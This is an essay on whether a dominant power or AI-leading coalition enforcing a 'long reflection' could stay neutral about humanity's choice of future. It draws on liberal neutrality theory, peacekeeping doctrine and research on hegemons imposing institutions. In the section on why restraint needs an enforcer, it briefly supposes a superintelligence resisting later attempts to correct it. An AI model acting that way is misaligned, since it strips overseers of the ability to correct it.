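# Whether a Dominant Power Can Stay Neutral About the Outcome of Humanity's Deliberation

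## The long reflection and the power that would enforce it

The long reflection is a proposed period, safe from catastrophe, in which humanity would put off irreversible choices while it works out what future it wants. The Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord developed the idea in interviews and books from 2018 onwards. The choice they mention most often is settling other star systems, which could fix the character of civilisation across enormous distances for billions of years.

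A pause like this works only if everyone keeps to it, so someone has to enforce it. The most likely enforcer is whoever is strongest at the time, perhaps the state or coalition that leads in artificial intelligence. Humanity would then settle its long-run future through discussion, bargaining and voting (the deliberation), while one participant could forbid any of the others from acting and very probably preferred a particular outcome. It is an open question whether that participant could stay neutral, and whether anyone else could tell if it had.

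### What Ord and MacAskill proposed

Aristotle thought harder about ethics than almost anyone and still defended slavery. MacAskill infers from errors like this that people today probably hold beliefs their descendants will find just as appalling. In a podcast interview, Wiblin and Harris's *Will MacAskill fears our descendants will probably see us as moral monsters* (2018), he therefore proposed that humanity first reduce the risk of extinction to almost nothing. It should then spend something like 10,000 years working out what is valuable, with perhaps 10 billion people taking part, before it settles other star systems or commits itself to one kind of civilisation. In a second interview, excerpted in MichaelA's *Quotes about the long reflection* (2020), he extended the period to perhaps a million years.

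In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord made the reflection the middle phase of a three-part strategy. Humanity first reaches "existential security", a state in which the risk of extinction, unrecoverable collapse or permanent dystopia is low and stays low. It then reflects, and then carries out what it has decided. In another interview, 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, he said the reflection should last as long as it needs to.

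The main argument for waiting is option value, the benefit of keeping a choice open until one knows more. Suppose humanity must choose between two plans that are equally likely to be right, where the right plan is worth 100 and the wrong one nothing. Choosing now is worth 50 on average. If reflection would identify the right plan nine times out of ten, waiting is worth 90, minus any value lost to the delay.

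Ord estimates that each year of delay shrinks the part of the universe humanity could ever reach by only about one part in five billion, as cosmic expansion carries galaxies out of reach. Waiting 10,000 years would lose one part in 500,000, and waiting a million years would lose one part in 5,000. These figures leave out the people who live and die during the wait, and the chance that a catastrophe ends it early. But a wrong choice could lose nearly everything. *For A Deep Reflection* gives an example from population ethics. Totalism adds up everyone's welfare, so it may favour creating vast numbers of barely happy minds. Critical-level views count a life as a gain only if its welfare exceeds some threshold, so the same vast population could make the universe worse than an empty one.

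Lukas Gloor, whose essay MichaelA also excerpts, thinks people overrate option value. The argument depends on careful, modest people being in charge when the option is to be used, and if they are, humanity has already avoided most of the bad futures. Gloor worries more about events passing a point of no return while such people are not in control. His point also applies to enforcement, because an option is valuable to humanity only if humanity gets to exercise it. If the enforcer in the two-plan example had picked its plan in advance, with no better information than anyone else, and could ensure that this plan won, the expected value would drop back to 50 and humanity would also have suffered the losses caused by the delay.

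MacAskill has since placed the long reflection within a broader idea he calls viatopia, a halfway stage from which society is well placed to reach one of the best futures open to it, even if nobody yet knows what that future looks like. *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* (MacAskill 2026) defines a viatopia numerically, as a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed "best feasible" outcome. Such an outcome is at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, judged from today. The long reflection is one candidate for viatopia. Another is Robert Nozick's scheme of many communities that each pursue their own utopia and that anyone may leave. MacAskill also no longer assumes that reflection must take millennia, because superintelligence (AI that far exceeds the best humans in all domains) could do an enormous amount of thinking in a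 short time.

MacAskill's provisional list of what a viatopia needs includes open options, deliberation in which better arguments win out over time, and enough stability that nobody can easily overturn the arrangements. Someone would have to maintain the last two. In a reply to the essay, Wei Dai objected that people disagree strongly about which arguments are better. A guardian charged with helping good arguments win would therefore have to take sides on what a good argument is. Another reader, David Mathers, pointed out that the essay leaves out concentration of power. MacAskill's definition leaves some room for this worry because it counts a society's whole history as its "outcome", so someone could accept the definition and still hold that a future under a benevolent dictator, however pleasant, could never be near-best.

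### Why the restraint needs an enforcer

The long reflection requires restraint from actions such as building stronger AI or sending ships to other stars. One party that breaks this restraint can decide the outcome for everyone. Nobody can call back a self-replicating probe that leaves the solar system at close to the speed of light, and nothing will catch it if it has enough of a head start. A superintelligence that protects its own goals might resist every later attempt to correct it.

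Ord's strategy describes what humanity would do if it acted as a single agent, and he acknowledges that it does not. In a 2020 Future of Life Institute podcast episode named after his book, *The Precipice*, he said that managing dangerous technology would not be so hard in a single-player game, but that with many players, if one country holds off, others may run ahead. He was speaking of technology in general, and he advised against spending effort on slowing it down, but the incentive to run ahead would be at least as strong when the prize is a galaxy.

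The longer the reflection lasts, the more likely it is that someone breaks the restraint. *What is existential security?* quotes Ord's point that a steady 1% risk of catastrophe per century gives humanity only another 100 centuries on average. The same arithmetic applies to defection. If *n* parties can break the restraint, and each has an independent chance *p* of doing so in any century, the restraint lasts *T* centuries with probability (1 − *p*)^(*nT*). With one such party, a 1% chance per century and a reflection of 10,000 years, the probability is 37%. With ten parties, it is about 1 in 23,000. Over a single century, though, the restraint would have about a 90% chance of surviving with ten parties, which is a good reason to prefer the shorter, AI-assisted versions of the long reflection.

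An enforcer lowers *p* by making defection unprofitable or impossible, which takes a lot of power. *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* quotes the economist's objection that this would take far more intrusive coordination than preventing a nuclear war does. The parties would also have strong motives to resist. Arden Koehler, one of Ord's interviewers at 80,000 Hours, asked whether the reflection might resemble politics, including its tribalism, more than moral philosophy. Ord answered that present political debate falls well short of the standard the reflection would need.

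Hegemonic stability theory is a family of arguments in international relations about who supplies order among states that have no government above them. In *The World in Depression* (1973), the economic historian Charles Kindleberger argued that the slump of the 1930s was so deep and long because no country kept its market open to others' goods, lent steadily abroad and stood ready as lender of last resort. Britain was no longer able to do this, and the United States was unwilling. He concluded that an open world economy needs one stabiliser. The political scientist Robert Gilpin put more weight on self-interest. In *War and Change in World Politics* (1981), he argued that a dominant power, or hegemon, enforces rules for other states without formally governing them, and shapes those rules largely to suit itself. Critics of the theory include Robert Keohane, who argued in *After Hegemony*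 (1984) that institutions can keep cooperation going after the hegemon has declined. But if the theory is even partly right, the power best able to supply the restraint would also expect something in return.

A hegemon fits badly with MacAskill's picture of the reflection. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), which *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* quotes at length, he asks for cultural diversity, fairly free migration and safeguards against any one culture growing strong enough to conquer the rest. These safeguards might include international limits on how populous a single country may become. Yet anyone able to impose such limits on the largest countries would have to be stronger than they are, and so would have the dominance he wants to prevent. That dominance may also be hard to undo. The reflection was supposed to postpone large, irreversible decisions, but critics summarised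 in the EA Forum's *Long reflection* argue that removing nearly all existential risk would itself require such decisions, including on global governance.

### How an AI project could come to hold that power

No state today could hold every other state to such a restraint. In *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, MacAskill and Hadshar (2026) explain how the first project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI at human level in all areas, might gain that ability. They wrote the note for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, and describe it as closer to work in progress than to a finished publication. Their argument has four steps.

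1. Suppose alignment is achievable, so that developers can make an AI system follow the rules they choose. The project then has to choose the rules. The obvious course is to give its governing board the last word, both where the rules are unclear and when someone wants to change them. By default the project then controls its AGI and whatever systems that AGI goes on to build.
2. Suppose there is also a large intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up AI research so much that AGI soon leads to superintelligence.
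3. Unless others check it quickly, the project gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead big enough for complete world domination. It might automate more than 99% of the economy, raise an army very fast, disarm other powers without bloodshed, stop rivals from building superintelligence by sabotage, persuasion or force, and seize the resources of space.
4. At that point the project determines what happens next for the world. It could give power back, for instance by publishing its models, but that too would be the project's decision.

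The argument depends most on its second and third steps, which in turn depend on how fast progress runs, how long it can continue, and how far the project can manage without outsiders such as chip suppliers. MacAskill and Hadshar say that nobody knows these quantities yet, and they claim only that the evidence cannot rule out an explosion that is very fast, sustained and concentrated. They list competitors soon catching up as another possibility, and in that case the argument fails at the third step.

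The risk of a project becoming a world government also depends on who runs it. A private company is the least likely to become one, because its own government starts with far more force, can watch what the company does and can take it over. A government project isn't subject to that check, though rival states could press it to share its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) by threatening war or threatening to withhold parts needed to make chips. Such threats work less well against a consortium of governments, which might contain the entire chip supply chain and would leave fewer adversaries outside, so outsiders would find it the hardest of the three to restrain. MacAskill and Hadshar still favour a consortium, made up of democracies and governed by temporary rules, because its members can restrain one another.

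Enforcing a long reflection would take less than world domination. The enforcer would need to detect and stop forbidden AI projects and launches, even when a great power was behind them. A hegemon capable of this could therefore emerge from a smaller lead than the one in step three, and other governments could still run their own affairs under it.

The abilities that make the restraint hold can also change the outcome of the deliberation, intentionally or not. A project that can persuade foreign governments to drop their superintelligence programmes can also persuade voters that one plan for space is better than another. Inspectors who search for hidden data centres will learn a good deal about what each party is planning. Deciding which rockets count as harmless affects who will be ready to leave when the restraint ends. Some writers would hand the policing to an AI system whose only task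 is to keep the peace, but somebody has to write that system's instructions. Holding a supreme power to its promises is a separate problem, and solving it, if that is possible, would not be enough, because an enforcer that kept every promise could still tilt the result by doing its ordinary job.

### Three groups and three plans

In a small example of a choice that an enforcer could tilt, three groups of equal size, A, B and C, have to choose one plan for the long-run future. The options are "Expand" (settle space soon), "Stay" (remain in the solar system) and "Divide" (give each community its own region). "Divide" is similar to how MacAskill once imagined splitting the universe into ten billion shares and letting people trade.

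| Group | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Expand | Stay | Divide |
| B | Stay | Divide | Expand |
| C | Divide | Expand | Stay |

All three rankings are plausible. Group A wants humanity to settle space as one civilisation, and would rather wait at home than see humanity break up. Group B distrusts settlement because it can't be reversed, but prefers agreed borders to a rush if settlement must happen. Group C cares most about living by its own rules. It would accept open expansion, which at least leaves room to move away, and its last choice is to share one solar system with everyone else indefinitely. Each plan is one group's first choice, another's second and the third's last, so the rankings by themselves favour no plan over the others.

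## What it would mean for the enforcer to be neutral

Suppose a dominant power enforces the restraint while groups A, B and C argue over Expand, Stay and Divide. If it promises to be neutral between the plans, it might mean that it won't try to make any of them win, or that its rules won't assume any of them is better. It might also mean that it will help and hinder all three equally, or that its presence won't change their chances. A power can keep one of these promises while breaking another.

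Philosophers have worked out the differences in debates about the state. Many liberals think a government should not take sides between its citizens' "conceptions of the good", their views about what makes a life worth living. Liberal Currents' *Defending Neutrality* traces the idea to 17th-century Europe, where writers such as Pierre Bayle and John Locke defended religious toleration. A plan for humanity's long-run future covers more than a religion does, but the definitions still apply fairly well.

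### Aim, justification, effects and treatment

In *Liberal Neutrality* (2012), the political theorist Alan Patten divides policy-making into the state's intentions, the policy it adopts, and the policy's foreseeable effects. Definitions of neutrality differ on which of these must be neutral.

Two of them concern intentions. A state violates neutrality of aim when it adopts a policy to make a particular conception of the good more or less successful. It violates neutrality of justification when its fundamental reason for a policy involves a judgement about the value of a particular conception. A power might want Stay to win only because one solar system is easier to police than a thousand. It would then violate neutrality of aim but not neutrality of justification, since its reason doesn't depend on whether staying is a good way for humanity to live.

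Patten's counterexample to both is an established church. The legislators don't know whether the majority's religion is true. They make it official because citizens will then see the state as more legitimate, which will help it pursue its other objectives. Their aim and their justification are both neutral, yet the state plainly favours one religion. An enforcer could similarly adopt the strongest group's outlook as the official philosophy of the restraint, purely to secure that group's cooperation.

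A state violates neutrality of effects when a policy makes one conception more or less successful than its rivals, compared with some baseline, and the state does nothing to offset the difference. Success can mean having more followers or being easier to put into practice. An established church violates neutrality under this definition, but so does almost everything else a state does. Basic freedoms make it harder for boring ways of life to keep their followers, and a fair distribution of income makes life harder for people with expensive tastes. Liberals don't think the state owes anyone compensation for either.

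Patten therefore proposes neutrality of treatment, which depends on the policy itself. A state violates it when its policies accommodate some conceptions more than others. He compares a neutral state to a philanthropist who gives two worthy projects the same amount of money, rather than giving each whatever it needs to reach the same level of success. If a state taxes the goods that one way of life needs at 15% and those of a rival at 25%, it treats the two ways of life unequally even if nobody changes their behaviour as a result. But a town that opens a field to every team sport treats softball and cricket equally, even if too few people like cricket to get a game together.

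Patten describes three ways for a state to treat outlooks equally, and an enforcer could use all of them. It can stay out of the matter and apply general rules to everyone. It can provide things that nearly every outlook needs, as a fire brigade does when it protects both synagogues and football clubs. Or it can give each outlook separate but comparable help, for instance by paying for engineering studies of Expand, Stay and Divide.

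### A ban on leaving the solar system

Now suppose the enforcer forbids launches beyond the solar system until the deliberation ends. The ban stops group A from doing what it most wants, while group B already lives roughly as it wants. Whether the ban is neutral depends on the enforcer's reasons and on what else it forbids.

| What the enforcer does, and why | Neutral in aim? | In justification? | In treatment? | In effects? |
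|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bans only launches, so that Stay wins, because it thinks Stay is the best plan | No | No | No | No |
| Bans only launches, so that Stay wins, because Stay is the cheapest to police | No | Yes | No | No |
| Bans only launches, because nobody can reverse them | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Bans every irreversible step towards any plan, because nobody can reverse them | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
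| Does the same, and gives Expand extra support to make up for lost ground | No | Yes | No | Yes |

The broader ban in the fourth row applies the same rule to all three groups. Group A can't launch, group B can't wreck the shipyards to keep everyone at home, and group C can't divide the solar system by permanent treaty. A century of this ban could still favour Stay, because children would grow up in a world that nobody leaves. The fifth row corrects for this, but only by deliberately helping one plan.

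Delaying expansion because it is irreversible is also less neutral than it seems. A member of group A who hopes to see another star in her lifetime loses something by waiting, even if, as Ord estimates, very little of the universe slips out of reach each year. If the enforcer ignores her loss because the universe will still be there later, it comes close to ranking her reasons for expansion below someone else's.

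The verdicts on effects compare each plan's chances with a baseline, the chances it would have had if the groups had decided together on the first day. Suppose each plan would then have had one chance in three, and that after a century under the broader ban the chances are 25% for Expand, 42% for Stay and 33% for Divide. Against that baseline, the ban has lowered Expand's chances by about 8 percentage points. But suppose Expand would have had an 80% chance without any restraint, because a single successful launch might decide the outcome. Against this second baseline, the same ban has lowered Expand's chances by 55 points.

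Andrew Lister points out in *Neutrality as a Basis for Minority Cultural Rights* (2015) that a policy that affects everyone equally compared with one alternative will usually affect them unequally compared with another. A judgment about its effects therefore means little without a chosen baseline. Lister follows the philosopher Robert Nozick in ruling some baselines out. Laws against assault benefit the weak more than the strong, but they aren't biased, because there are independent reasons to forbid assault.

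A defender of the ban could say the same about launches. If nobody has a right to decide the future of the galaxy for everyone else, then Expand has no claim to the 80% it would have had in a free-for-all. Group A could answer that settling an empty planet, unlike assault, has no victim. To choose the baseline, the enforcer has to decide whether settling space wrongs the people who stay behind, which is a large part of what the groups disagree about.

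### Objections to equal treatment

Neutrality of treatment also faces the baseline problem. Lister points out that giving groups the same thing often doesn't treat them equally in the sense that matters. A philanthropist who gives equal sums to a school in a rich neighbourhood and a school in a poor one has arguably not treated their pupils as equals. Lister considers a geometric alternative, in which each outlook has an ideal point in a space of possible policies. The neutral policy is the same distance from each ideal point or, when there are more than two outlooks, the one that minimises the total distance. He rejects this as the main test because a just policy on religious freedom shouldn't be halfway between tolerance and persecution. Deciding which equalities count requires a theory of justice.

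Patten's reply, *Equal Recognition* (2015), largely accepts this. His baseline is a fair opportunity for self-determination, meaning that each person has a fair chance to pursue their own conception of the good. Lister then asks what would stop someone from choosing a different baseline, such as a fair opportunity to flourish, with flourishing defined by one particular philosophy. Patten answers that if meaningful work counts as part of flourishing, people who prefer leisure end up with fewer resources for the lives they want. An enforcer convinced that humanity can flourish only in space could choose its baseline the same way, giving every group an equal share of starships and calling that fair, though group B would have no use for them.

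Other critics have offered test cases, which Patten answers in *Equal Citizenship, Neutrality, and Democracy* (2017). Chiara Cordelli, who prefers neutrality of justification, imagines a state that sends humanitarian aid through a religious organisation because no other channel works as well. She considers the policy neutral. Patten thinks it is not neutral, because it gives one religion a selective benefit, although it may still be justified. An enforcer would often face this choice. If group A owned most of the ships suitable for patrols, hiring them could be sensible but would still give A money and experience.

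Cordelli also imagines a state that favours a religion only symbolically, without reducing anyone's opportunities. Patten used to treat such symbols as a sort of tax on the people they exclude. He now adds a separate principle, fair access to the state's symbolic resources. Patrol ships bearing the slogan "Earth is our home" would violate this principle even if they stopped every group's launches in the same way.

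Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen suggests "neutrality of disposition", which allows a state to help a struggling culture as long as it would help any other culture in the same position. Patten objects that a football referee who favours the losing side to make the match more exciting is not neutral, even if he would do the same for the other team. Patten is right that this kind of help is not neutral. But a long reflection exists to keep options open, and that is a much better reason to support a fading outlook than excitement is to favour a losing team. An enforcer might sometimes do better to give up equal treatment for this reason and admit that it is not being neutral.

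It is also unclear whether equal treatment means equal support for each outlook or for each person. Patten and Helder De Schutter disagree about this for languages. De Schutter wants the state to offer the same services in each language. Patten would give each speaker the same resources, since otherwise a tiny group such as Belgium's German speakers could claim a full and very expensive set of services. The three groups in the example are the same size, so both rules give the same result. If group C made up 1% of humanity, Divide would get a third of the enforcer's support under De Schutter's rule and a hundredth under Patten's.

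### Neutrality and impartiality

If group A launches a ship anyway, the enforcer has to stop it and so can't be neutral between people who keep to the restraint and people who break it. The enforcer can still be impartial, which means applying the rule the same way to everyone.

UN Peacekeeping's *Principles of peacekeeping* says peacekeepers should be impartial in their dealings with the parties but not neutral in carrying out their mandate, just as a good referee is impartial but still penalises fouls. Impartiality is one of the basic principles in the 2008 Capstone Doctrine, which the UN training manual *Principles of UN Peacekeeping* (2024) places at the highest level of peacekeeping policy.

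According to *Impartial Use of Force in United Nations Peacekeeping*, neutrality and impartiality both once meant keeping an equal distance from the warring parties. That also meant using as little force as possible, because any one use of force usually falls on one side. The meanings diverged in the 1990s, as missions took on more tasks. *Taking Sides in Peacekeeping* argues that impartiality has since come to include the values and norms that the UN wants to project, and reports that some writers call the result "imperial" impartiality. An enforcer's idea of impartiality could expand in the same way, from stopping launches to promoting the kind of society that its leaders think would never want to launch.

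The referee comparison shows how an enforcer could punish a breach without preferring an outcome. But the comparison is limited, because a referee doesn't write the rules or play for either team, and both teams have agreed to the match. UN peacekeepers also deploy with the consent of the main parties, and UN Peacekeeping warns that a mission without that consent risks becoming a party to the conflict. If group A never agreed to the restraint, policing it would look more like what the UN calls peace enforcement, which does not require the main parties' consent.

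Impartial enforcement is also only as fair as the rule being enforced. An enforcer who applied a rule that banned only launches with perfect consistency would always stop group A but would never stop group B.

### Neutrality for reasons that are not neutral

Some philosophers doubt that neutrality makes sense at all. In *A Theory of Justice*, John Rawls asked which principles people would choose if they didn't know their place in society or their own conception of the good. Thomas Nagel objected in 1973 that this "original position" already assumes a liberal, individualistic view, on which the best anyone can hope for is to follow their own path without interference. A similar objection applies to the long reflection, which assumes that nobody yet knows what humanity should do, that argument is a good way to find out, and that everyone should take part. Someone who believes that God has already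 revealed humanity's purpose may reject all three assumptions.

Patten answers that the reasons for being neutral don't have to be neutral themselves. The United States might stay out of a quarrel between Denmark and Norway to preserve its friendship with Sweden. That reason is partial in a way, but the United States is still neutral in the quarrel. Patten calls this kind of neutrality "downstream" because it follows from other values. In his own theory, it follows from fair opportunity for self-determination, and it is a weighty reason that stronger reasons can override. An enforcer's neutrality could follow from the judgement that humanity should make this choice together.

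This shows that neutrality is coherent, but it gives the believer no reason to accept it. Ian Carroll, in *On Scepticism, Neutrality and the Social Contract* (2006), warns that a defence of neutrality built on a moral value may beg the question against anyone who rejects that value. He tries to avoid moral premises by imagining rational agents who bargain over the terms of their society. He argues that, under certain minimal conditions, they would agree on a kind of neutrality of effects rather than the neutrality of justification that most liberals defend. But he concedes that coalitions might form and dissolve indefinitely, leaving no stable agreement. An enforcer probably can't offer the believer a neutral argument for the restraint. It could still argue, on practical grounds, that without the restraint some rival might act first and make the believer's plan impossible.

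Perfectionists have a different objection, that some ways of living are objectively better than others and the state may promote them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy*, Joseph Raz feared that strict neutrality would endanger many cherished parts of our culture. He also argued that people need a range of worthwhile options to be autonomous, and that a state may have to keep such options available. Patten thinks modern societies already contain thousands of options, which is normally more than enough. That answer works less well for the deliberation, where only a handful of plans might have organised support, and one could disappear when its last advocates gave up.

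George Sher argues that governments have as much right as private individuals to promote the good. Patten's main reply is about fairness. A policy that steers people towards a better way of life never persuades everyone, and the people it fails to persuade still pay for it. Their own way of life may also become more expensive and less rewarding as others abandon it. Sher's comparison fits an enforcer especially badly, because an enforcer can stop people from leaving the solar system, which a private citizen campaigning for Stay can't do.

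Richard Arneson challenges this argument by removing the burden. He imagines a state that uses a windfall to subsidise opera, at no cost to taxpayers. Patten replies that fans of musicals might still lose out if opera drew some of the audience away from musicals, but he accepts that the unfairness could be slight and the subsidy worthwhile. An enforcer that favours one plan can't defend itself this way. Opera and musicals can both thrive, but humanity's deliberation picks only one plan, so every percentage point the enforcer adds to Expand's chances comes from Stay or Divide.

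### From citizens to other peoples

All of this concerns a state and its own citizens, whereas a dominant power would apply its rules to people who didn't elect it and can't remove it. Patten assumes what he calls a standard liberal package, which includes basic liberties, fair equality of opportunity and democratic procedures, and asks what neutrality adds to it. Because his argument assumes the package, the state can tell someone who complains that their way of life is failing that the conditions are fair. A dominant power can't give that answer unless those conditions also hold between countries.

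Groups don't start with fair shares at present, and the effect could be large. If group A owned 90% of the world's wealth, an enforcer that gave each group equal help would leave A far ahead. Patten admits that neutrality of treatment depends on a particular view of fairness, on which people should get fair shares and then live with the results. That view doesn't support equal treatment when the starting shares are unfair. The enforcer could redistribute wealth first, but this would take more power and many contested judgements about what each people deserves.

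Patten distinguishes claims about who gets to decide a question from standards for whoever does decide it, and puts his theory among the standards. A hegemon that treated every outlook perfectly evenly could therefore still wrong other peoples by settling matters that were theirs to settle. Most defenders of empire have made claims about how evenly it treated its subjects, but those claims did not address the objection of subjects who wanted it to leave.

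Finally, a neutral party is normally not involved in the dispute, but a dominant power would be. Its citizens would belong to groups A, B and C like everyone else, and its example would influence other countries whatever its policy. It could not reasonably ask its own people to have no opinion for a century. But neutrality need not cover everything a government does. In his later work Rawls limited it to "constitutional essentials". An enforcer could likewise keep the rules of the restraint and the deliberation neutral while its citizens, and perhaps its delegates, argued for whichever plan they liked. Outsiders would then worry about how well it kept its enforcement separate from its advocacy.

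### The case for taking sides

The three groups so far have all been decent, but suppose a fourth, D, wants to rule everyone else permanently. An enforcer that was neutral towards D would have to protect its plan alongside the others and stand aside if it won. Suppose D has a 5% chance of winning and permanent tyranny is worth −1,000. Otherwise the deliberation is worth 90, as in the earlier two-plan example if delay loses no value. The expected value then falls to 35.5. An enforcer that could be relied on to veto D, and to do nothing else, would bring it back to 90. It seems perverse to give up that much to stay neutral towards a group that would end that neutrality.

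A related argument is that somebody's values will shape the new order regardless, so they should be good ones. Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, makes this argument about AI in *2028* (2026). It holds that the political systems in which people build the most advanced AI will shape its rules and norms, and it wants democracies to do this rather than the Chinese Communist Party. Authoritarian governments have always depended on people to carry out surveillance and repression, and AI could remove that limit. Anthropic also expects a close race to push companies into releasing models before taking proper precautions. It notes that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations as of 2025.

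Anthropic therefore recommends tighter controls on advanced chips, action against companies that copy American models by harvesting their outputs, and wider export of American AI. It thinks these could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, which would give democracies time to set the rules and a stronger position for bargaining with authoritarian states, including over safety. The company would gain commercially if its Chinese competitors fell behind, which is a reason to check its argument but doesn't refute it. If Anthropic is right, a democracy that stayed strictly neutral could leave the job of enforcer to a government with no interest in neutrality.

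Much of this is compatible with a downstream view. Patten thinks a state owes no neutrality to conceptions that reject other people's self-determination. Someone who holds such a conception and demands neutral treatment is claiming a fair opportunity for himself while asking the state to deny it to others. Patten later gives the example of a racist who wants to receive public services in an all-white setting. Equal service limits what the racist can do, but he has no complaint of unfairness, because the limit protects the equal citizenship of others. For the same reason, Group D has no complaint about a veto.

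Perfectionists can accept a restricted form of neutrality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Steven Wall's version, on which a state that promotes the good should be even-handed between ideals that reason cannot rank as better or worse. This principle is riskier for an enforcer to apply. The enforcer would have to decide which plans reason can rank, and humanity would be holding a long reflection because it didn't yet know.

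Patten's boundary also needs care, because almost any plan eventually denies somebody a say. Group B could argue that Expand takes away later generations' chance to keep humanity in one place. Group A could reply that Stay denies a say to the trillions of people who would have lived elsewhere. An enforcer that accepted either argument could exclude a main contender in the name of defending the deliberation. It would be safer to exclude only plans that would stop other participants from taking part in this decision or in later ones about their own lives. The enforcer would then still owe neutrality to a religious community that wanted strict rules in its own region but let people leave. The exclusion would apply to plans rather than people, so members of group D could still argue about everything else. Whether authoritarian governments should have a vote is a separate question.

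The value of even this narrow veto depends on who holds it. If the enforcer would use it to impose a tyranny of its own with probability *m*, the expected value is 90 − 1,090*m*. That is higher than the 35.5 of strict neutrality only when *m* is below 5%, which was the chance of tyranny without a veto. So the veto is worth having only if its holder is less likely to impose a tyranny than the deliberation is to end in one. A broader power to promote good values would be harder to justify, because it would give the enforcer more ways to go wrong.

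Anthropic's argument supports democratic leadership during the transition more strongly than it supports a democratic choice of destination. People in democracies would disagree about Expand, Stay and Divide as much as anyone. A democratic coalition could therefore take the lead and protect everyone's ability to take part while staying neutral between the three plans. Its members would have particular reason to stay neutral, because MacAskill's point that people today probably hold beliefs their descendants will find appalling applies to them too.

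Neutrality is difficult in practice because the coalition would not automatically lose its lead when the deliberation began. Anthropic hopes for a cycle in which the lead and the coalition strengthen each other. The same cycle would make the coalition better able to settle the deliberation in its own favour. If the Chinese government expected this, it would have more reason to race and less reason to consent to a restraint. Anthropic believes that a large American lead offers the best prospects for engagement with China, but it gives little evidence about how China would respond to a lead that looked permanent.

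### What an enforcer could achieve

No enforcer could satisfy all four definitions at once. The extra support for Expand in the last row of the table is an attempt at neutrality of effects, but it violates neutrality of aim because its purpose is to make one plan more successful, and neutrality of treatment because the other plans get no similar support. If the restraint itself makes some plans more likely to succeed than others, the enforcer can either correct the imbalance or leave it in place.

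An enforcer cannot be neutral in its effects in any general sense, because a policy that affects groups equally when measured against one baseline will affect them unequally when measured against another. At most, the enforcer could agree on a baseline with the groups in advance and stay close to it. That would require forecasting how opinion would have developed over a century without the restraint, and nobody could check those forecasts.

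Neutrality of aim is possible in principle, though it would be easier for a body created only to enforce the restraint than for a great power with its own hopes for the future. In either case, outsiders can't observe the enforcer's aims directly. Neutrality of justification is possible between people who accept that humanity should decide together, but not towards those who reject the deliberation itself.

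An enforcer could also achieve neutrality of treatment between the plans that deserve it, if someone has settled the baseline and whether to count people or plans. Together with impartial punishment of anyone who breaks the restraint, this is the most useful promise it could make, because other people can inspect rules and budgets. Group A could still lose ground even if the enforcer didn't cheat.

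## How past dominant powers spread their own institutions

No power has yet enforced a long reflection, so the nearest historical evidence concerns political institutions. The strongest states of the past sometimes let weaker ones choose between monarchy and republic, or between communism and democracy, and sometimes chose for them. These choices concerned a much shorter future than a long reflection would, but people cared enough to fight over them, and the strongest states usually preferred one outcome.

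### Promotion by force

In *The Foreign Imposition of Domestic Institutions*, the political scientist John Owen (2002) identified 198 cases between 1555 and 2000 in which one state used force to promote political institutions inside another. He counted preserving institutions as well as changing them, so the list includes both the Soviet suppression of the Hungarian uprising of 1956, which kept a communist system in place, and the American occupation of Japan, which replaced one system with another. Because the list covers only force, the most costly way to promote institutions, it leaves out most of what states do through aid, trade and broadcasting.

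Owen's count also leaves out the occasions when a strong state could have imposed institutions and didn't. It can therefore show what states promote when they use force, and in which periods they do so most, but not how likely a dominant power is to interfere.

The cases fall into three clusters. Owen later extended the study in a book, *The Clash of Ideas in World Politics* (2010), which dates the clusters to 1520 to 1650, 1770 to 1850, and 1917 to the present, according to Haas (2012) in *Review Essay on John M. Owen*. The conflicts were roughly between Catholic and Protestant rulers in the first period, monarchists and republicans in the second, and communists, fascists and liberal democrats in the third. States used force to promote institutions much less often in the long gaps between these periods. States of several regime types took part, and the same states did it repeatedly. Their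 targets tended to be unstable and strategically important, and they tended to promote their own institutions.

Owen explains the clusters by two conditions that reinforce each other. One is insecurity, which gives great powers a reason to expand their influence. The other is an ideological dispute that divides people inside many countries at once, so that each has a faction sympathetic to a foreign power. That power can then put its sympathisers in office, set up the institutions most likely to keep them there, and gain an ally. Rulers also fear revolution at home. As Haas describes the argument, a rival ideology's success abroad may encourage its domestic supporters to attempt one, so suppressing it in a neighbouring country makes the government safer.

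Dominant powers don't always promote their own institutions. In an extended version of Owen's list, which adds a few cases such as the 1953 coup in Iran, researchers recorded whether each state had promoted its own type of regime. The Soviet Union did so in 13 of 14 cases from 1944 onwards, but the United States in only 12 of 23.

| Period | American cases | Cases promoting America's own type of regime |
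|---|---|---|
| 1944–1945 | 7 | 7 |
| 1950–1973 | 10 | 0 |
| 1983–1999 | 6 | 5 |

For more than twenty years of the Cold War, the United States used force or covert action for friendly governments that were not democratic under this coding. This fits Owen's view that states promote institutions to gain influence. It also means a power may stop promoting its own institutions when something else would win it a more reliable ally.

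More recent evidence also suggests that great powers care more about allies than about ideas. *Great Power Interventions* (Siroky, Popovic and Jenne, 2025) summarises a study of four decades of civil wars, arms transfers and UN Security Council debates. The study found that great powers intervened mostly to rescue governments they already supported, and very rarely to export their type of regime. A country that had bought major weapons from a great power in the previous five years was roughly 60% more likely to receive its military support when a civil war broke out. Great powers were no more likely to intervene against governments that systematically abused human rights than against others.

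These findings conflict with Owen's less than they seem to, since his list includes interventions that preserved an existing government. But they point to a different danger for the deliberation. An enforcer that behaved this way would start with no favourite among Expand, Stay and Divide. It would protect whichever group admitted its inspectors and supplied its patrols, which would help that group's plan.

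### Sudden rises in power

The political scientist Seva Gunitsky studied other forms of influence as well as force. In *From Shocks to Waves* (2014), he argued that abrupt shifts of power among the leading states, which he calls hegemonic shocks, set off waves of domestic reform in other countries. More countries adopt the rising power's type of regime, and fewer keep the declining power's. He developed the argument in his book *Aftershocks* (2017), which covers the two world wars, the Great Depression and the collapse of the Soviet Union.

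Gunitsky's main statistical models use about 7,000 observations, one for each country in each year from 1900 to 2000. The outcome is a country's score on Polity IV, a 21-point scale from full autocracy to full democracy. The main predictor is the yearly change in America's share of the power held by the leading states, which Gunitsky measures with an index of military strength, industry and population. He controls for national income, economic growth, a country's past regimes and how many of its neighbours are democracies.

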